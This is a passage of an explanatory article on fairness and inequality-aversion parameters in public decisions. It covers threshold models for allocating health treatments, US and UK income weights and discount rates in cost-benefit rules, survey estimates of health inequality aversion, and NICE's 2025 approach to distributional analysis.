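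Raising Δ above 3.4 doesn't help the worst-off patients. They stay at 0.4 QALYs in every later row, because treatment can't take them any higher, while the average falls. The package for 3.4 to 4.0 therefore does at least as well as every later one on both the total and the worst-off group's outcome. According to Chen and Hooker, Gerdessen and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that varying Δ can produce solutions that are not efficient compromises between these two measures. Chen and Hooker reply that this is to be expected, since the function also takes account of how many people are disadvantaged. That describes the function accurately, but it gives the bypass patients little reason to accept the result.

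### Priority in sequence

Chen and Hooker (2021), in *Combining Leximax Fairness and Efficiency in a Mathematical Programming Model*, say the weakness arises because only the lowest outcome matters within the range. Once the worst-off group has received what little can help it, the outcomes of the other disadvantaged groups don't affect the function's value. They consider this common in practice. In the health example, the weakness also allowed dialysis patients with better prognoses to receive treatment before most of the sicker ones.

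A transfer from a richer person to a poorer one can even lower the function's score. With Δ = 3, moving one unit from the richest person to the middle one changes the outcomes from (0, 1, 5) to (0, 2, 4) and lowers the score from 8 to 7. This violates the Pigou–Dalton principle, although Chen and Hooker prove that the function meets a weaker version, which covers only transfers where everyone above some level gives equally and everyone below another level receives equally.

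Their revision replaces the single calculation with a sequence:

1. Maximise the original function, and fix the lowest outcome at the level it reaches.
2. Maximise a second function that gives priority to the lowest of the remaining outcomes, and fix that one too.
3. Continue until the next-lowest outcome is more than Δ above the bottom. The last calculation then settles everyone who remains, by total benefit.

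With the outcomes sorted from lowest to highest, the function at step k (from the second step on) is

$$(n-k+1)\min\{u_{(k)},\,u_{(1)}+\Delta\}+\sum_{i=k}^{n}\max\{u_{(i)}-u_{(1)}-\Delta,\;0\}$$

The person whose turn it is has a weight of n − k + 1 while they are within the range, so priority declines gradually from the worst-off person upwards. At Δ = 0, the procedure maximises total benefit. At a very high Δ, it is meant to give a leximax solution, which makes the lowest outcome as high as possible, then the second-lowest, and so on.

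Chen and Hooker ran the procedure on the same 33 groups. These are some of the results without a tie-breaking rule:

| Δ (QALYs) | Pacemaker (of 3) | Bypass (of 9) | Kidney transplant (of 2) | Dialysis (of 12) | Average QALYs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 3 | 9 | 2 | 0 | 7.54 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 7.54 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 7.45 |
| 1–1.9 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 10 | 7.23 |
| 3.4–4.55 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 12 | 7.09 |
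| 5.35–6.59 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 12 | 7.12 |
| 8.44–11.5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 12 | 6.94 |
| 13 and up | 0 | 4 | 0 | 12 | 5.94 |

Dialysis now enters at a fairness parameter of 0.3 instead of 3.4, with patient groups added mostly in order of need. The worst-off group still enters only at 3.4, because treatment adds just 0.1 QALYs per patient. Some of the most seriously ill bypass patients keep their surgery at every value. Pacemakers drop out at high values, although they are among the cheapest treatments per QALY, because their candidates have the best prospects without treatment.

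The revision makes the result more sensitive to Δ. The original table has 11 ranges of Δ, and the new one has 18, eight of them below 1 QALY. With ties broken in favour of total benefit, there are 27. Reversals still occur. One pacemaker group loses its treatment at Δ = 3.4, regains it at 5.35 and loses it again at 6.60.

The results for kidney transplants are hard to reconcile with the purpose of the revision. These patients can expect 1 QALY without a transplant and 5 or 7 with one, yet both groups go without transplants in most ranges from 0.7 upwards, including the highest. The budget could cover them, since all the dialysis and both kinds of kidney transplant together would cost about £1.6 million. The likely cause is a tie at 1 QALY. One dialysis group reaches only that level even with treatment, so the procedure can pick an untreated transplant group as the next-lowest and fix it there.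 A true leximax solution would give both groups transplants.

### Assigning neighbourhoods to shelters

In Chen and Hooker's second experiment, on disaster planning, an agency decides where to build shelters within a budget and assigns each neighbourhood to one of them. Each neighbourhood's outcome is the distance to its shelter, counted as a negative number. The two test cases are adapted from standard warehouse-location problems, so the neighbourhoods are not real places. Both have 50 neighbourhoods, but one has 25 possible sites and a budget of 150,000, and the other has 50 sites and a budget of 300,000.

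As Δ rises, several badly placed neighbourhoods get closer shelters, while residents of some of the best placed neighbourhoods have to travel further. The most remote neighbourhoods soon stop gaining because they are far from every possible site. Under the original rule, only the most distant neighbourhood would have mattered for equity, and the rest of the plan would have been arbitrary or would have minimised total travel.

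Here too, a higher Δ doesn't always help the disadvantaged. In the larger case, some badly placed neighbourhoods become worse off as Δ rises from 15 to 22, because priority extends to neighbourhoods that are better off than they are. They recover at higher values. In the smaller case, average travel distance drops when Δ reaches about 30. Chen and Hooker suggest discarding the solutions between 23 and 30, since the plan at about 30 is more equitable and also involves less travel.

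Computing a plan for one value of Δ never took more than 18 seconds, so an agency could look at the plans for dozens of values in one sitting.

### Choosing Δ

Hooker and Williams recommend a similar approach because they expect disagreement over Δ. They advise policymakers to compute the allocations for several values of Δ in typical scenarios, ask stakeholders which they prefer, and adopt the value that produced the most popular or least objectionable allocation. That value then applies to every later budget, so stakeholders argue about it only once. Chen and Hooker similarly suggest adjusting Δ and re-solving the problem until the parties within Δ of the worst-off are the ones who should have priority.

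This advice is sensible, but it would work equally well for alpha, because the stakeholders are judging allocations and Δ only labels the one they chose. The health results also cast doubt on carrying the value over to later budgets, because the jump at 5.60 would move if either of two numbers in the data, 6.0 and 0.4, changed. Neither experiment involved real decision-makers, so there is no direct evidence that people find Δ easier to choose.

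An official who has settled on a value of Δ must still specify which threshold rule it applies to. Williams and Cookson, the health economists who proposed the two-person rule in 2000, also proposed the reverse, which maximises total benefit until the gap reaches Δ and then puts the worst-off first. Chen and Hooker extended this second rule to any number of people, and it avoids the problem with transfers. But under this rule, a higher Δ means less concern for equality instead of more. In the power-cut example, an official with Δ = 28 picks the equal Plan B under the first rule and the unequal Plan A under the second.

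The mirror image may also be closer to what many people mean by fairness, because it gives the worst-off more priority as the gap widens. Hooker and Williams defend the opposite approach by pointing to cases where the worst-off patient is very hard to help, and they cite surveys in which most people favour the worst-off only up to a point. However, their two-person rule with Δ = 6 ranks (0, 51) above (22, 22), even though (0, 51) leaves one district with no electricity.

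Hooker and Williams also suggested letting Δ vary with how well off people are. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* develops a related idea for triage, with a welfare function that gives more weight to total benefit when overall welfare is low and to the worst-off when it is high. The framework also allows the reverse, so planners would have to choose how priorities change with overall welfare instead of choosing one number.

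Other recent proposals aim for a parameter that is easier to interpret. *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?* (2025) considers judging health policies by the outcome at a chosen quantile of the population, where a lower quantile means more concern about inequality. A planner can picture the person at the tenth percentile. But the score doesn't change when people already below that point become worse off, which is the same problem Chen and Hooker set out to fix. *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* (2025) uses a fixed poverty line, so who counts as poor no longer depends on how the worst-off person is doing. The planner must still choose a second number for how strongly to keep gains to everyone else from outweighing the interests of the poor. The paper leaves both values to be estimated.

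## Income weights in United States and United Kingdom cost-benefit rules

A government that writes a fairness parameter into its general rules has to pick the number before anyone knows which projects it will affect, so it can't see what each value would do, as stakeholders can when they choose Δ by comparing allocations. The United States adopted such a parameter in November 2023 and withdrew it fifteen months later. The United Kingdom has a similar one in the Green Book, the Treasury's manual for appraising public projects.

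Cost-benefit analysis converts the effects of a policy into money, usually by estimating what people would pay for them, and adds up the amounts. A dollar normally counts the same whoever gets it, which amounts to alpha = 0 for income. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets out the method for federal agencies in Circular A-4, which covers regulations, and Circular A-94, which covers spending. The 2023 revisions let agencies multiply each income group's net benefits by a weight before adding them up. OMB's *Circular A-94* (2023) contains the formula:

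$$w_i = \left(\frac{y_i}{y_{\text{med}}}\right)^{-\varepsilon}$$

Here $y_i$ is the group's median income after taxes and transfers, and $y_{\text{med}}$ is the US median. The elasticity ε is roughly the percentage by which the value of an extra dollar falls when income rises by 1%. The ratio of two groups' weights equals the exchange rate under alpha-fairness when alpha = ε. OMB's default for ε was 1.4, and recent editions of the Green Book use 1.3.

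| Income relative to the median | ε = 1 | ε = 1.3 | ε = 1.4 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 4 | 6.1 | 7.0 | 16 |
| One half | 2 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 4 |
| Twice | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Four times | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.06 |

The weights apply to costs as well as benefits, so a regulation that raises the price of something poor households buy can look worse after weighting.

*Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2023) reports that OMB let agencies decide whether to use weights but always required them to publish the unweighted result. Agencies could treat the weighted figure as their main estimate unless it was less informative about the regulation's effects on welfare. A footnote also let them use a different elasticity where they thought it more appropriate.

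### Where 1.4 came from

OMB presented 1.4 as an estimate of how quickly money loses value to people as they get richer. OMB's *Preamble* (2023), which accompanied the draft of Circular A-4 in April, lists nine studies based on four kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Estimates of ε |
|---|---|
| How much people dislike financial risk | 0.7, 1.2–1.8, 3–4 |
| How reported happiness rises with income | 1.20, 1.39 |
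| How readily people shift spending between years | 1.7 |
| How much more people pay for safety as they get richer | 0.5–0.6, 0.5–0.7, 1.44 |

The first kind of evidence is how much people will pay to avoid risk. If each extra dollar is worth less than the one before, losing 10,000 dollars hurts more than winning 10,000 helps, so people will pay to avoid an even bet between the two. The more they pay, the faster the value of an extra dollar must fall.

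The nine estimates average 1.4 when each range is counted at its midpoint. OMB acknowledged that a different selection would have produced a different average. Leaving out the highest estimate, which comes from stock market data, lowers the average to 1.14 and reduces the weight for someone on a quarter of the median income from 7 to 4.8. Leaving out the three safety studies instead raises the average to 1.67 and the weight to 10. Still, the median of the nine is 1.39, so 1.4 is a fair summary of this list.

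The bigger difficulty is that the studies measured people's reported happiness and the choices they make about their own money and safety. None of them measured how much people think a poor person's dollar should count against a rich person's, which is closer to what surveys of the English public ask about health. Deriving income weights from these studies also requires assuming that income affects everyone's wellbeing in the same way and that the government should maximise the sum of wellbeing, which is a utilitarian view. An official who also wanted to give priority to people with low wellbeing would need a number above 1.4, but could not work out how far above from studies of gambling or saving.

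The UK's figure of 1.3 comes from one of the studies on OMB's list, in which Layard, Mayraz and Nickell estimated an elasticity of 1.26 from six surveys of happiness and life satisfaction. The gap between 1.3 and OMB's 1.4 therefore reflects which studies each government counted, not how much either dislikes inequality.

US agencies were already using several values for related purposes. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used 1.66 in a model of the economy and values from 1.02 to 1.42 for discounting climate damage. The Department of Transportation used 1.0 to project how the value placed on safety would grow with incomes.

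### A flood wall that changes districts

Suppose an agency can afford one flood wall and must choose between two districts with the same number of households. In the first, households have the median income, and the wall would prevent $13 million of damage. In the second, households have a quarter of the median income, and the wall would prevent $2 million of damage because their homes are cheaper. The wall would cost the same in either district, and the same taxpayers would pay for it.

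Without weights, the middle-income district gets the wall by a wide margin. At the British value of ε = 1.3, the poor district's benefit counts as 12.1 million, and the middle-income district still gets the wall. At the American value of ε = 1.4, that benefit counts as 13.9 million, and the poor district gets the wall instead. The decision switches at ε = 1.35.

As in the earlier examples, a small error in ε reduces the weighted benefit, the agency's own standard, by only about 7%, but it changes whose homes flood.

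### Who pays, and whose safety

In the flood example it is obvious who benefits, but with many regulations it is unclear who gains or who pays. A factory that has to install a filter may raise its prices, hold down wages or accept lower profits, and Circular A-94 asks analysts to trace such costs to the households that finally bear them. If the factory's owners have four times the median income and absorb a cost of 1 million dollars, that cost counts as 0.14 million at ε = 1.4. If they pass it on to customers with a quarter of the median income, it counts as 7 million, or 48 times as much. For some regulations, uncertainty about who pays will matter far more than the choice between ε = 1.3 and 1.4. Fraas, Graham and colleagues (2025) discuss the modelling and data problems in *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation*.

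Reductions in the risk of death, which make up the largest share of the measured benefits of US regulations, are harder still to weight. Richer people pay more for safety, but agencies use the same value for everyone. In Circular A-94, OMB advised caution about weighting such values, because using an average may already account for differences in income. In the final Circular A-4, it told agencies not to weight them. OMB reasoned that the amount people will pay for safety has an income elasticity of 1.4, the same elasticity used in the weights, so using a uniform value is equivalent to applying the weights.

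But two of the three safety studies on OMB's list put this elasticity between 0.5 and 0.7. At 0.6, using a uniform value gives people on a quarter of the median income a weight of 2.3, while their money would get a weight of 7. The exemption avoids valuing poor people's lives above rich people's, which many readers will welcome, but the explanation for it doesn't fit the evidence very well.

### The same number sets the discount rate

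The elasticity also affects how much future benefits count. If incomes grow by 2% a year, people in 100 years will be about 7.4 times as rich as people today. With today's income as the reference, the income-weight formula gives their dollars a weight of 0.135 at an elasticity of 1 and 0.018 at an elasticity of 2. A benefit of 1,000 dollars in 100 years is worth about 135 dollars today in the first case and 18 in the second.

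Economists usually express this as an annual discount rate, using a rule named after the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey:

$$r = \delta + \eta g$$

In the Ramsey rule, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η (eta) is the same elasticity as ε. δ is the discount rate applied to wellbeing simply because it comes later. The figures above assume δ = 0 and continuous compounding, so the rates are 2% and 4%.

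Raising η therefore gives more weight to poor people today and, as long as incomes keep growing, less weight to future generations. Someone who cares strongly about both groups can offset the second effect by lowering δ, but not below zero unless they are willing to value future wellbeing above present wellbeing. Once δ reaches zero, any change in η that gives one group more weight gives the other less.

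Neither government used the same elasticity throughout its rules. The Green Book's 2022 edition uses an elasticity of 1.3 for income weights but 1 in its standard discount rate of 3.5%, which is 1.5% for time preference and the risk of catastrophe plus 2% growth multiplied by the elasticity. Using 1.3 in both places would raise the rate to 4.1%, so a benefit of £1,000 in 30 years would be worth £300 today instead of £356.

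In the United States, OMB set the discount rate at 2.0%, based on the return on ten-year government bonds after inflation. The draft discussed the Ramsey rule as an alternative, but Febrizio and colleagues found that OMB removed most of this discussion from the final version. Under that rule, growth of 2% and an elasticity of 1.4 would imply a rate of at least 2.8%, and a benefit of 1,000 dollars in 100 years would be worth 61 dollars today instead of 135. OMB preferred market rates because they reflect trade-offs that people actually make. This is reasonable for a regulation whose effects last ten or twenty years, but less convincing for effects a century away, since the people affected aren't in today's bond market.

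OMB used 1.4 to adjust for risk. If a household has an even chance of earning 50,000 or 100,000 dollars, the certain income it would consider equally good is the p-mean of the two amounts at p = 1 − 1.4 = −0.4, or about 69,000 dollars. The household would therefore give up about 6,000 dollars of its 75,000-dollar average income to avoid the risk. The same formula applies to inequality between two households, but people may view a gamble they choose quite differently from poverty they were born into.

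Specialists don't agree on η either. Drupp and colleagues surveyed about 200 experts on discounting and published the results in 2018. OMB pointed out that the experts' mean answer for η, 1.35, was close to its own 1.4. But the median answer was 1, and individual answers ranged from 0 to 5. For someone with a quarter of the median income, that range gives weights from 1 to 1,024.

### The cost of a tonne of carbon dioxide

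Climate policy depends heavily on the discount rate because much of the damage comes late. In 2022, the EPA published draft estimates of the harm caused by an extra tonne of carbon dioxide, adding up the damage over almost three centuries. It used three pairs of δ and η, which it chose to match evidence on interest rates:

| Near-term discount rate | δ | η | Cost per tonne emitted in 2020, in dollars |
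|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 0.01% | 1.02 | 340 |
| 2.0% | 0.20% | 1.24 | 190 |
| 2.5% | 0.46% | 1.42 | 120 |

A regulation that cuts emissions at a cost of 150 dollars a tonne, with no other benefits, passes the test in the first two rows and fails in the third. The difference comes from increases in both η and δ, which raise the discount rate. At the growth rate these figures imply, about 1.45% a year, η accounts for slightly more than half of the rise in the rate.

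A stronger aversion to inequality thus seems to justify doing less about climate change, because most of the victims will live in the future, when the models assume people will be richer. However, the EPA applied η only between generations, not between countries. If it had also weighted damage by the incomes of the countries that suffer it, a higher η would have given more weight to floods and crop failures in poor countries, and the cost per tonne could have risen or fallen.

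### Objections and withdrawal

All the past presidents of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis and the two most recent editors of the field's main journal signed a letter opposing the weights in the draft. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *On Draft Circular A4, Behavioral Biases, and Discount Rates* objected that seemingly technical modelling choices can hide policy judgements, and predicted that OMB would revise the circular repeatedly "as the political winds blow".

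Supporters replied that the usual method already favors richer people. Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) explains that when a dollar is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one, the same effect on their lives is measured as fewer dollars for the poor person. The Economic Policy Institute called ignoring this "a clear empirical flaw". Liscow and Sunstein (2024), in *Efficiency vs. Welfare in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, defended the weights for federal spending.

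The supporters are right that leaving out weights is itself a value judgement. Febrizio and colleagues note that OMB called the unweighted figures "traditionally-weighted", since everyone's weight is 1. In the flood example, equal weights favour the middle-income district largely because its homes are more expensive. Income weights at least put the judgement in a formula that people can dispute, although calling 1.4 an empirical estimate partly hides that judgement.

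The critics' best argument is that projects should maximise total benefits and leave redistribution to taxes and cash transfers, which many economists consider less wasteful. Suppose the agency builds the wall in the middle-income district, and the government then taxes that district to pay the poor district $5 million. OMB estimated in Circular A-94 that raising a dollar of tax costs the economy an extra 25 cents, so the middle-income district would lose $6.25 million of its $13 million. Both districts would still be better off than if the wall were built in the poor one.

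OMB answered that such compensation is unlikely. An agency that builds flood walls can't levy the tax, and without the transfer the poor district gets nothing. The tax argument is a good reason for a legislature to prefer cash transfers to badly placed walls, but a weaker reason for an agency to ignore who gets the wall when no transfer will follow.

A compromise is to leave the total unweighted and report separately who gains and who loses. Agencies were already supposed to do this under the 2003 version of Circular A-4, but they seldom did it well. OMB cited a review of 24 major regulations in which none of the analyses showed how the net benefits were distributed.

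In January 2025, the White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025) ordered OMB to revoke the revised Circular A-4 and bring back the 2003 version. OMB did so in February (Dudley, 2025, *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis*). In April, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) restored the 1992 version of that circular. The revised Circular A-4 had applied to new proposals for less than a year, and to most final regulations for less than two months.

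The prediction about political change had come true, although the order revoked the whole circular, including the lower discount rate, and did not single out the value of 1.4. The standard calculation for US regulations again counts a dollar the same whoever gets it.

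## Health spending in England: asking the public for the parameter

OMB derived its value of 1.4 from how people treat their own money and safety. Health economists have tried a more direct method, asking members of the public how they would share health gains between richer and poorer groups and calculating alpha from the answers.

The best-known English value comes from Robson, Asaria and colleagues (2016), in *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England*. Respondents to their online survey learned that the richest fifth of people in England can expect about 74 years in full health and the poorest fifth about 62. They then chose seven times between two government programmes. Programme A always adds 7 healthy years for the richest fifth and 3 for the poorest, or 10 in all. Programme B always adds 3 years for the richest, but its gain for the poorest shrinks from one choice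 to the next:

| Choice | B's gain for the poorest fifth | B's total gain | Alpha at which A and B tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 11 | −1.42 |
| 2 | 7 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | 1.67 |
| 4 | 5 | 8 | 3.86 |
| 5 | 4 | 7 | 7.43 |
| 6 | 3 | 6 | egalitarian limit |
| 7 | 2 | 5 | none |

Someone who wants only the largest total picks B in the first choice, calls the second a tie and picks A from then on. The longer a respondent keeps picking B, the higher their alpha.

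The median respondent picked B five times and then switched to A, so they would find the programmes equally good if B's gain for the poorest were somewhere between 4 and 3 years. Robson and colleagues take the midpoint, 3.5, and look for the alpha at which the two programmes then score the same:

$$77^{1-\alpha} + 65.5^{1-\alpha} = 81^{1-\alpha} + 65^{1-\alpha}$$

The solution is 10.95. With this value, at the starting levels of 62 and 74 years, a small gain for the poorest fifth counts almost seven times as much as the same gain for the richest fifth.

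Robson and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 10.95 to 10.95 for the median alpha of their 244 respondents. The interval has no width because the median stayed in the same answer category when they resampled the data. That category covers every alpha above 7.43, so the interval overstates how precisely the median is known.

### How far the value moves

Other surveys have produced very different medians. The last column below applies each median to the English figures of 62 and 74 years so that they can be compared.

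| Survey | Median alpha | Weight on the poorer group |
|---|---|---|
| UK, sliders, groups not labelled by income | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Norway, groups not labelled by income | 3.52 | 1.9 |
| Netherlands | 5.36 | 2.6 |
| United States, little screening | 9.1 | 5.0 |
| England, online | 10.95 | 6.9 |
| United States, intensive screening | 12.12 | 8.5 |
| Japan | 13.9 | 12 |
| Australia | 27.16 | 122 |
| England, face-to-face interviews | 28.9 | 166 |

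In Canada, no value of alpha fits the median respondent's answers. Even the discounting experts' values, which ranged from 0 to 5, were closer together than these medians.

One of the two English values is more than two and a half times the other. Robson and colleagues suggest that people may give more egalitarian answers to an interviewer than they do online. The earlier survey also offered half-year steps, which let respondents express more extreme views, and it lacked the animated video that the online survey used to make people think more slowly.

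Inattention also seems to affect people's answers a good deal. Robson, Harlass and Brück (2026), in *Health Inequality Aversion and Rank-Dependent Income Weights in the Netherlands*, put the same seven choices to 1,101 Dutch adults and checked whether they understood the task. The median of 5.36 comes from the 472 who passed every check. Of the least careful respondents whose answers could be classified, 18% chose A every time and 20% chose B every time, compared with 1% and 5% of the most careful. But older, poorer and less educated people failed the checks more often, so screening leaves them underrepresented. Reweighting by age, sex and education corrects for this only if those who failed would otherwise have answered like similar people who passed.

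The statistical method can also change the answer. Robson, O'Donnell and Van Ourti (2023), in *Aversion to Health Inequality*, asked 337 people in the UK to divide budgets among three imaginary people, who gained different amounts of health from each unit of money. Alpha was 1.4 when they treated all the answers as coming from a single decision-maker, but the median was 3.2 when they estimated a separate alpha for each participant. When they compared two invented policies, the one with the higher average health ranked higher under the pooled alpha, but the more equal one ranked higher under the separate alphas of 51.3% of participants.

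Even if decision-makers agreed on alpha, the weight for the poorest would still depend on how analysts measure health. *The Apparent Discrepancy Between Social Inequality in Disability-Free and Quality-Adjusted Life Expectancy* reports that, at an alpha of 10, the most deprived group gets a weight of 4.79 if analysts use a standard quality-of-life questionnaire and 21.69 if they count years in good health. The second measure shows a larger ratio between the groups, and a high alpha magnifies the difference between the two measures.

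Estimates of inequality aversion also depend on the good being shared and the question asked. Hurley, Mentzakis and Walli-Attaei (2020), in *Inequality aversion in income, health, and income-related health*, found that people were on average more averse to inequality in income than in health. For income, *How does exposure to COVID-19 influence health and income inequality aversion?* reports values close to zero from leaky-bucket questions and much larger values from methods such as asking people to choose a society for an imaginary grandchild.

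Survey results are more consistent on whether people are averse to health inequality than on how strongly. In the English online survey, 82% of respondents would give up some total health to reduce inequality, as would 88% in the Dutch survey. But of the 15 studies in *How averse are the UK general public to inequalities in health*, eight found aversion to inequality, two found none and five gave mixed results.

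### One median for a divided public

Researchers report medians because some respondents have an infinite alpha, which makes an average impossible. But a median gives no idea of how far apart people are. These are the percentages of respondents by type of answer:

| Type of answer | Netherlands | England | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the richer group | 3.3 | 15.6 | 32.7 |
| Wants the largest total | 8.3 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
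| Gives the poorer group extra weight | 73.1 | 51.0 | 20.7 |
| Counts only the worst-off group | 1.3 | 3.6 | 4.3 |
| No alpha fits | 13.8 | 27.0 | 40.9 |

People in the last row prefer B even in the sixth choice, where B gives the poorest no more than A does and gives the richest four years less. They would accept worse health for some people, with no gain to anyone, to narrow the gap. This view is coherent, but it breaks the monotonicity axiom, so no p-mean can represent it. People with this view made up more than a quarter of the English respondents, and their answers helped determine the median parameter.

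The American figures come from *Public preferences for reducing health inequality in the US* (Shimamoto, Doran and Cookson, 2026). Of the 440 respondents with usable answers, 132 chose A every time, even in the first choice, where B gives both a larger total and more to the poor. Another 154 chose B every time. Only 35 people, or 8%, gave the median answer. Shimamoto and colleagues acknowledge that some of this division may come from people clicking the same button to finish quickly. Among the 104 respondents who took at least fifteen minutes, the median alpha was about 4.5, half the headline figure.

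In the Canadian province of Ontario, Hurley and colleagues found two clusters of values of alpha for health. Nearly half the participants showed very little aversion to inequality, while 48% had an alpha above 3. The median lay between 1 and 1.5, so a policy based on it would suit few people in either cluster.

Using the median is still defensible. With two programmes and two groups, the preferred programme changes at most once as alpha rises, so the programme that a person with the median alpha prefers would also win a majority vote. In the American survey, 53% preferred B when it gave the poorest 4 years, but 55% preferred A when B gave them 3.

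But the argument fails with three groups, where the preference between two policies can reverse twice as alpha rises. Of the earlier policies X and Y, X is better at alpha = 0 and alpha = 2, and Y is better at alpha = 1. If a third of the public holds each of these values, the median is 1, which favors Y, but two thirds of the public prefer X. Health analyses usually divide the population into five or more groups.

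### Bowel cancer reminders and the switching value

Uncertainty about alpha matters only if it changes the decision, and distributional cost-effectiveness analysis can test whether it does. An ordinary cost-effectiveness analysis compares treatments by their cost and the total health they produce, while the distributional version also estimates who gains and who loses.

*Distributional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* (Asaria, Griffin and Cookson, 2015) demonstrates the method on England's bowel cancer screening programme, which posted a test kit every two years to people aged 60 to 74. Asaria, Griffin and Cookson estimated that roughly two thirds of men in the least deprived areas would return the kit, but only about 40% in the most deprived. They compared two ways of raising uptake. A universal reminder sends everyone a letter endorsed by their family doctor. It costs £3.50 per person and raises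 uptake by 6 percentage points. A targeted reminder sends a personal letter and an information pack only to the more deprived areas and to those with the most residents from the Indian subcontinent. It costs £7 per person and raises uptake by 12 points.

The analysis has four steps:

1. Estimate how many healthy years each group can expect now.
2. Add each group's gain from the reminder and subtract the health it loses because the money is no longer available for other care. Asaria and colleagues assume that every £20,000 spent costs one QALY elsewhere and spread these losses evenly over the population.
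3. Decide which inequalities are unfair. An analyst who sees nothing unfair in women living longer than men removes that difference from the figures.
4. Compare total health and inequality. If neither option is better on both counts, score them at a range of alphas and report the switching value.

The universal reminder produces about 1,000 more QALYs per million people than the targeted reminder, or roughly nine hours of healthy life per person, but the targeted reminder leaves less inequality. The targeted reminder ranks higher once alpha exceeds 8, or 0.12 on the Kolm scale.

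The targeted reminder is better at the English median of 10.95, and the universal one is better at the Dutch median of 5.36. However, a committee that knows the switching value only has to decide whether its alpha is above 8, not choose an exact number. For groups with 62 and 74 healthy years, it would be deciding whether a small gain for the poorer group should count more than about four times as much as the same gain for the richer one. This is still a hard question, but people can discuss it without knowing what alpha is.

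The English survey favours the targeted reminder, but less firmly than the figure of 10.95 suggests. A person with an alpha of 8 would find the survey's two programmes equally good if B gave the poorest about 3.9 years. The median respondent's indifference point was somewhere between 3 and 4 years, so the survey doesn't quite rule out the universal reminder.

The switching value also depends on the earlier steps. Asaria and colleagues repeated the calculation with all the losses from displaced care falling on the least healthy group. The universal reminder was then better than the targeted one at all three alphas they tried (1, 7 and 30), and at 30 having no screening was better still. With the losses falling on the healthiest group, the targeted reminder was already better at 7. If the analyst considers inequality between deprived and wealthy areas fair, the universal reminder is better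 at all three values. A committee that sees only the figure of 8 could easily debate alpha when the more important question is whose care will be cut.

### What NICE decided

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) appraises treatments for the health service in England. In May 2025, it accepted distributional analysis but rejected the parameter. NICE's *Support document* (2025) tells companies not to weight QALYs by patients' social characteristics and explicitly rules out functions with an inequality aversion parameter. A company that submits a distributional analysis shows the health gained, the health lost elsewhere and the net effect for each of five deprivation groups. It first divides the losses equally, then tests two alternatives in which more deprived groups bear more of them. In the steeper alternative, the most deprived fifth bears 24% of the losses and the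 least deprived fifth bears 16%.

NICE explained its refusal in its *Health inequalities modular update consultation* (2025). Several of those it consulted had pointed to the wide range of survey values. Others wanted temporary weights until better research was available. NICE doubted that research would ever produce a definitive set of weights, and argued that health inequalities differ too much in their causes and the groups they affect for one set to suit them all.

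NICE leaves two judgements to its committees. They decide whether a treatment's effect on inequality is "substantial", a word NICE declined to define. If it is, they may adjust the price they will accept for a QALY, which was then usually £20,000 to £30,000. They can raise it for a treatment that reduces inequality and lower it for one that increases inequality.

One respondent objected that this is still a form of weighting. NICE replied that there is no *fixed* implicit parameter, because the judgement varies from case to case. That is true, but each decision still implies a value. Suppose two groups of equal size have 62 and 74 healthy years. A treatment helps only the poorer group, and every £30,000 spent on it takes away one QALY, with the loss split equally between the groups. If a committee will pay at most £36,000 per QALY gained, its implied alpha is about 2.3. At an alpha of 10.95,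 it should be willing to pay up to about £52,000. No alpha would justify more than £60,000, because the poorer group bears half the losses.

The surveys gave NICE good reason not to adopt a single number, but they are a much weaker reason to exclude switching values. The wording of the ban appears to exclude them, because calculating a switching value requires the same functions. A committee could use a switching value to see what its decision implies and still be free to decide either way. Switching values would also make it easier to see whether two committees had treated similar cases alike.

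NICE's *Monitoring and implementation of the health inequalities modular update* (July 2026) identified only two appraisals with published deliberations on such evidence since the change. For zanidatamab, a treatment for biliary tract cancer, the committee concluded that the effect on inequality would be negligible. For pembrolizumab, used against cervical cancer, the committee criticised the company's analysis but accepted that the drug could reduce inequality and that this could affect the acceptable price. NICE had expected few cases because it intends the provision for exceptional circumstances.

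### Inferring the parameter from past decisions

If asking people gives unstable answers, an analyst could try to infer the parameter from officials' past choices. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, work out when this is possible. They assume that the analyst knows how much each person would have gained from every option, and sees either the score an official gave each option or, more realistically, which of two options the official preferred. They also assume that the official ranks options by a p-mean, perhaps with extra weight for some people, and may make random mistakes.

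An official who picks the targeted reminder over the universal one has an alpha above 8, but that one choice doesn't show whether it is 9 or 900. Only further choices with switching values close to the official's alpha would narrow the range much.

Pardeshi and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons an analyst needs grows with the logarithm of the number of people affected if everyone's weight is known. If the analyst also has to learn the weights, the number of comparisons grows slightly faster than the number of people. Random mistakes increase the number needed in both cases.

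However, the guarantee applies to predicting the official's next choice, not to finding the right p. It is also very conservative. For five groups with known weights, the formula requires about 2.6 million comparisons to ensure, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is within ten percentage points of the lowest any p could achieve. Far fewer would probably be enough in practice, although this has not been proven by the theorem.

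Pardeshi and colleagues tested their method on data from an American charity that distributes donated food. Earlier researchers had modelled how 18 people involved, including donors, volunteers and recipients, valued the possible destinations for a donation. Pardeshi and colleagues then picked a p, simulated noisy choices from it and checked whether their method could recover it. With more data and less noise, the method predicted choices well. But when p was −1.62 and the data consisted of comparisons, its estimates of p varied considerably, possibly because changes in p affect the fit less when p is negative. This weakness could matter for health, because the English median of 10.95 corresponds to a p of −9.95.

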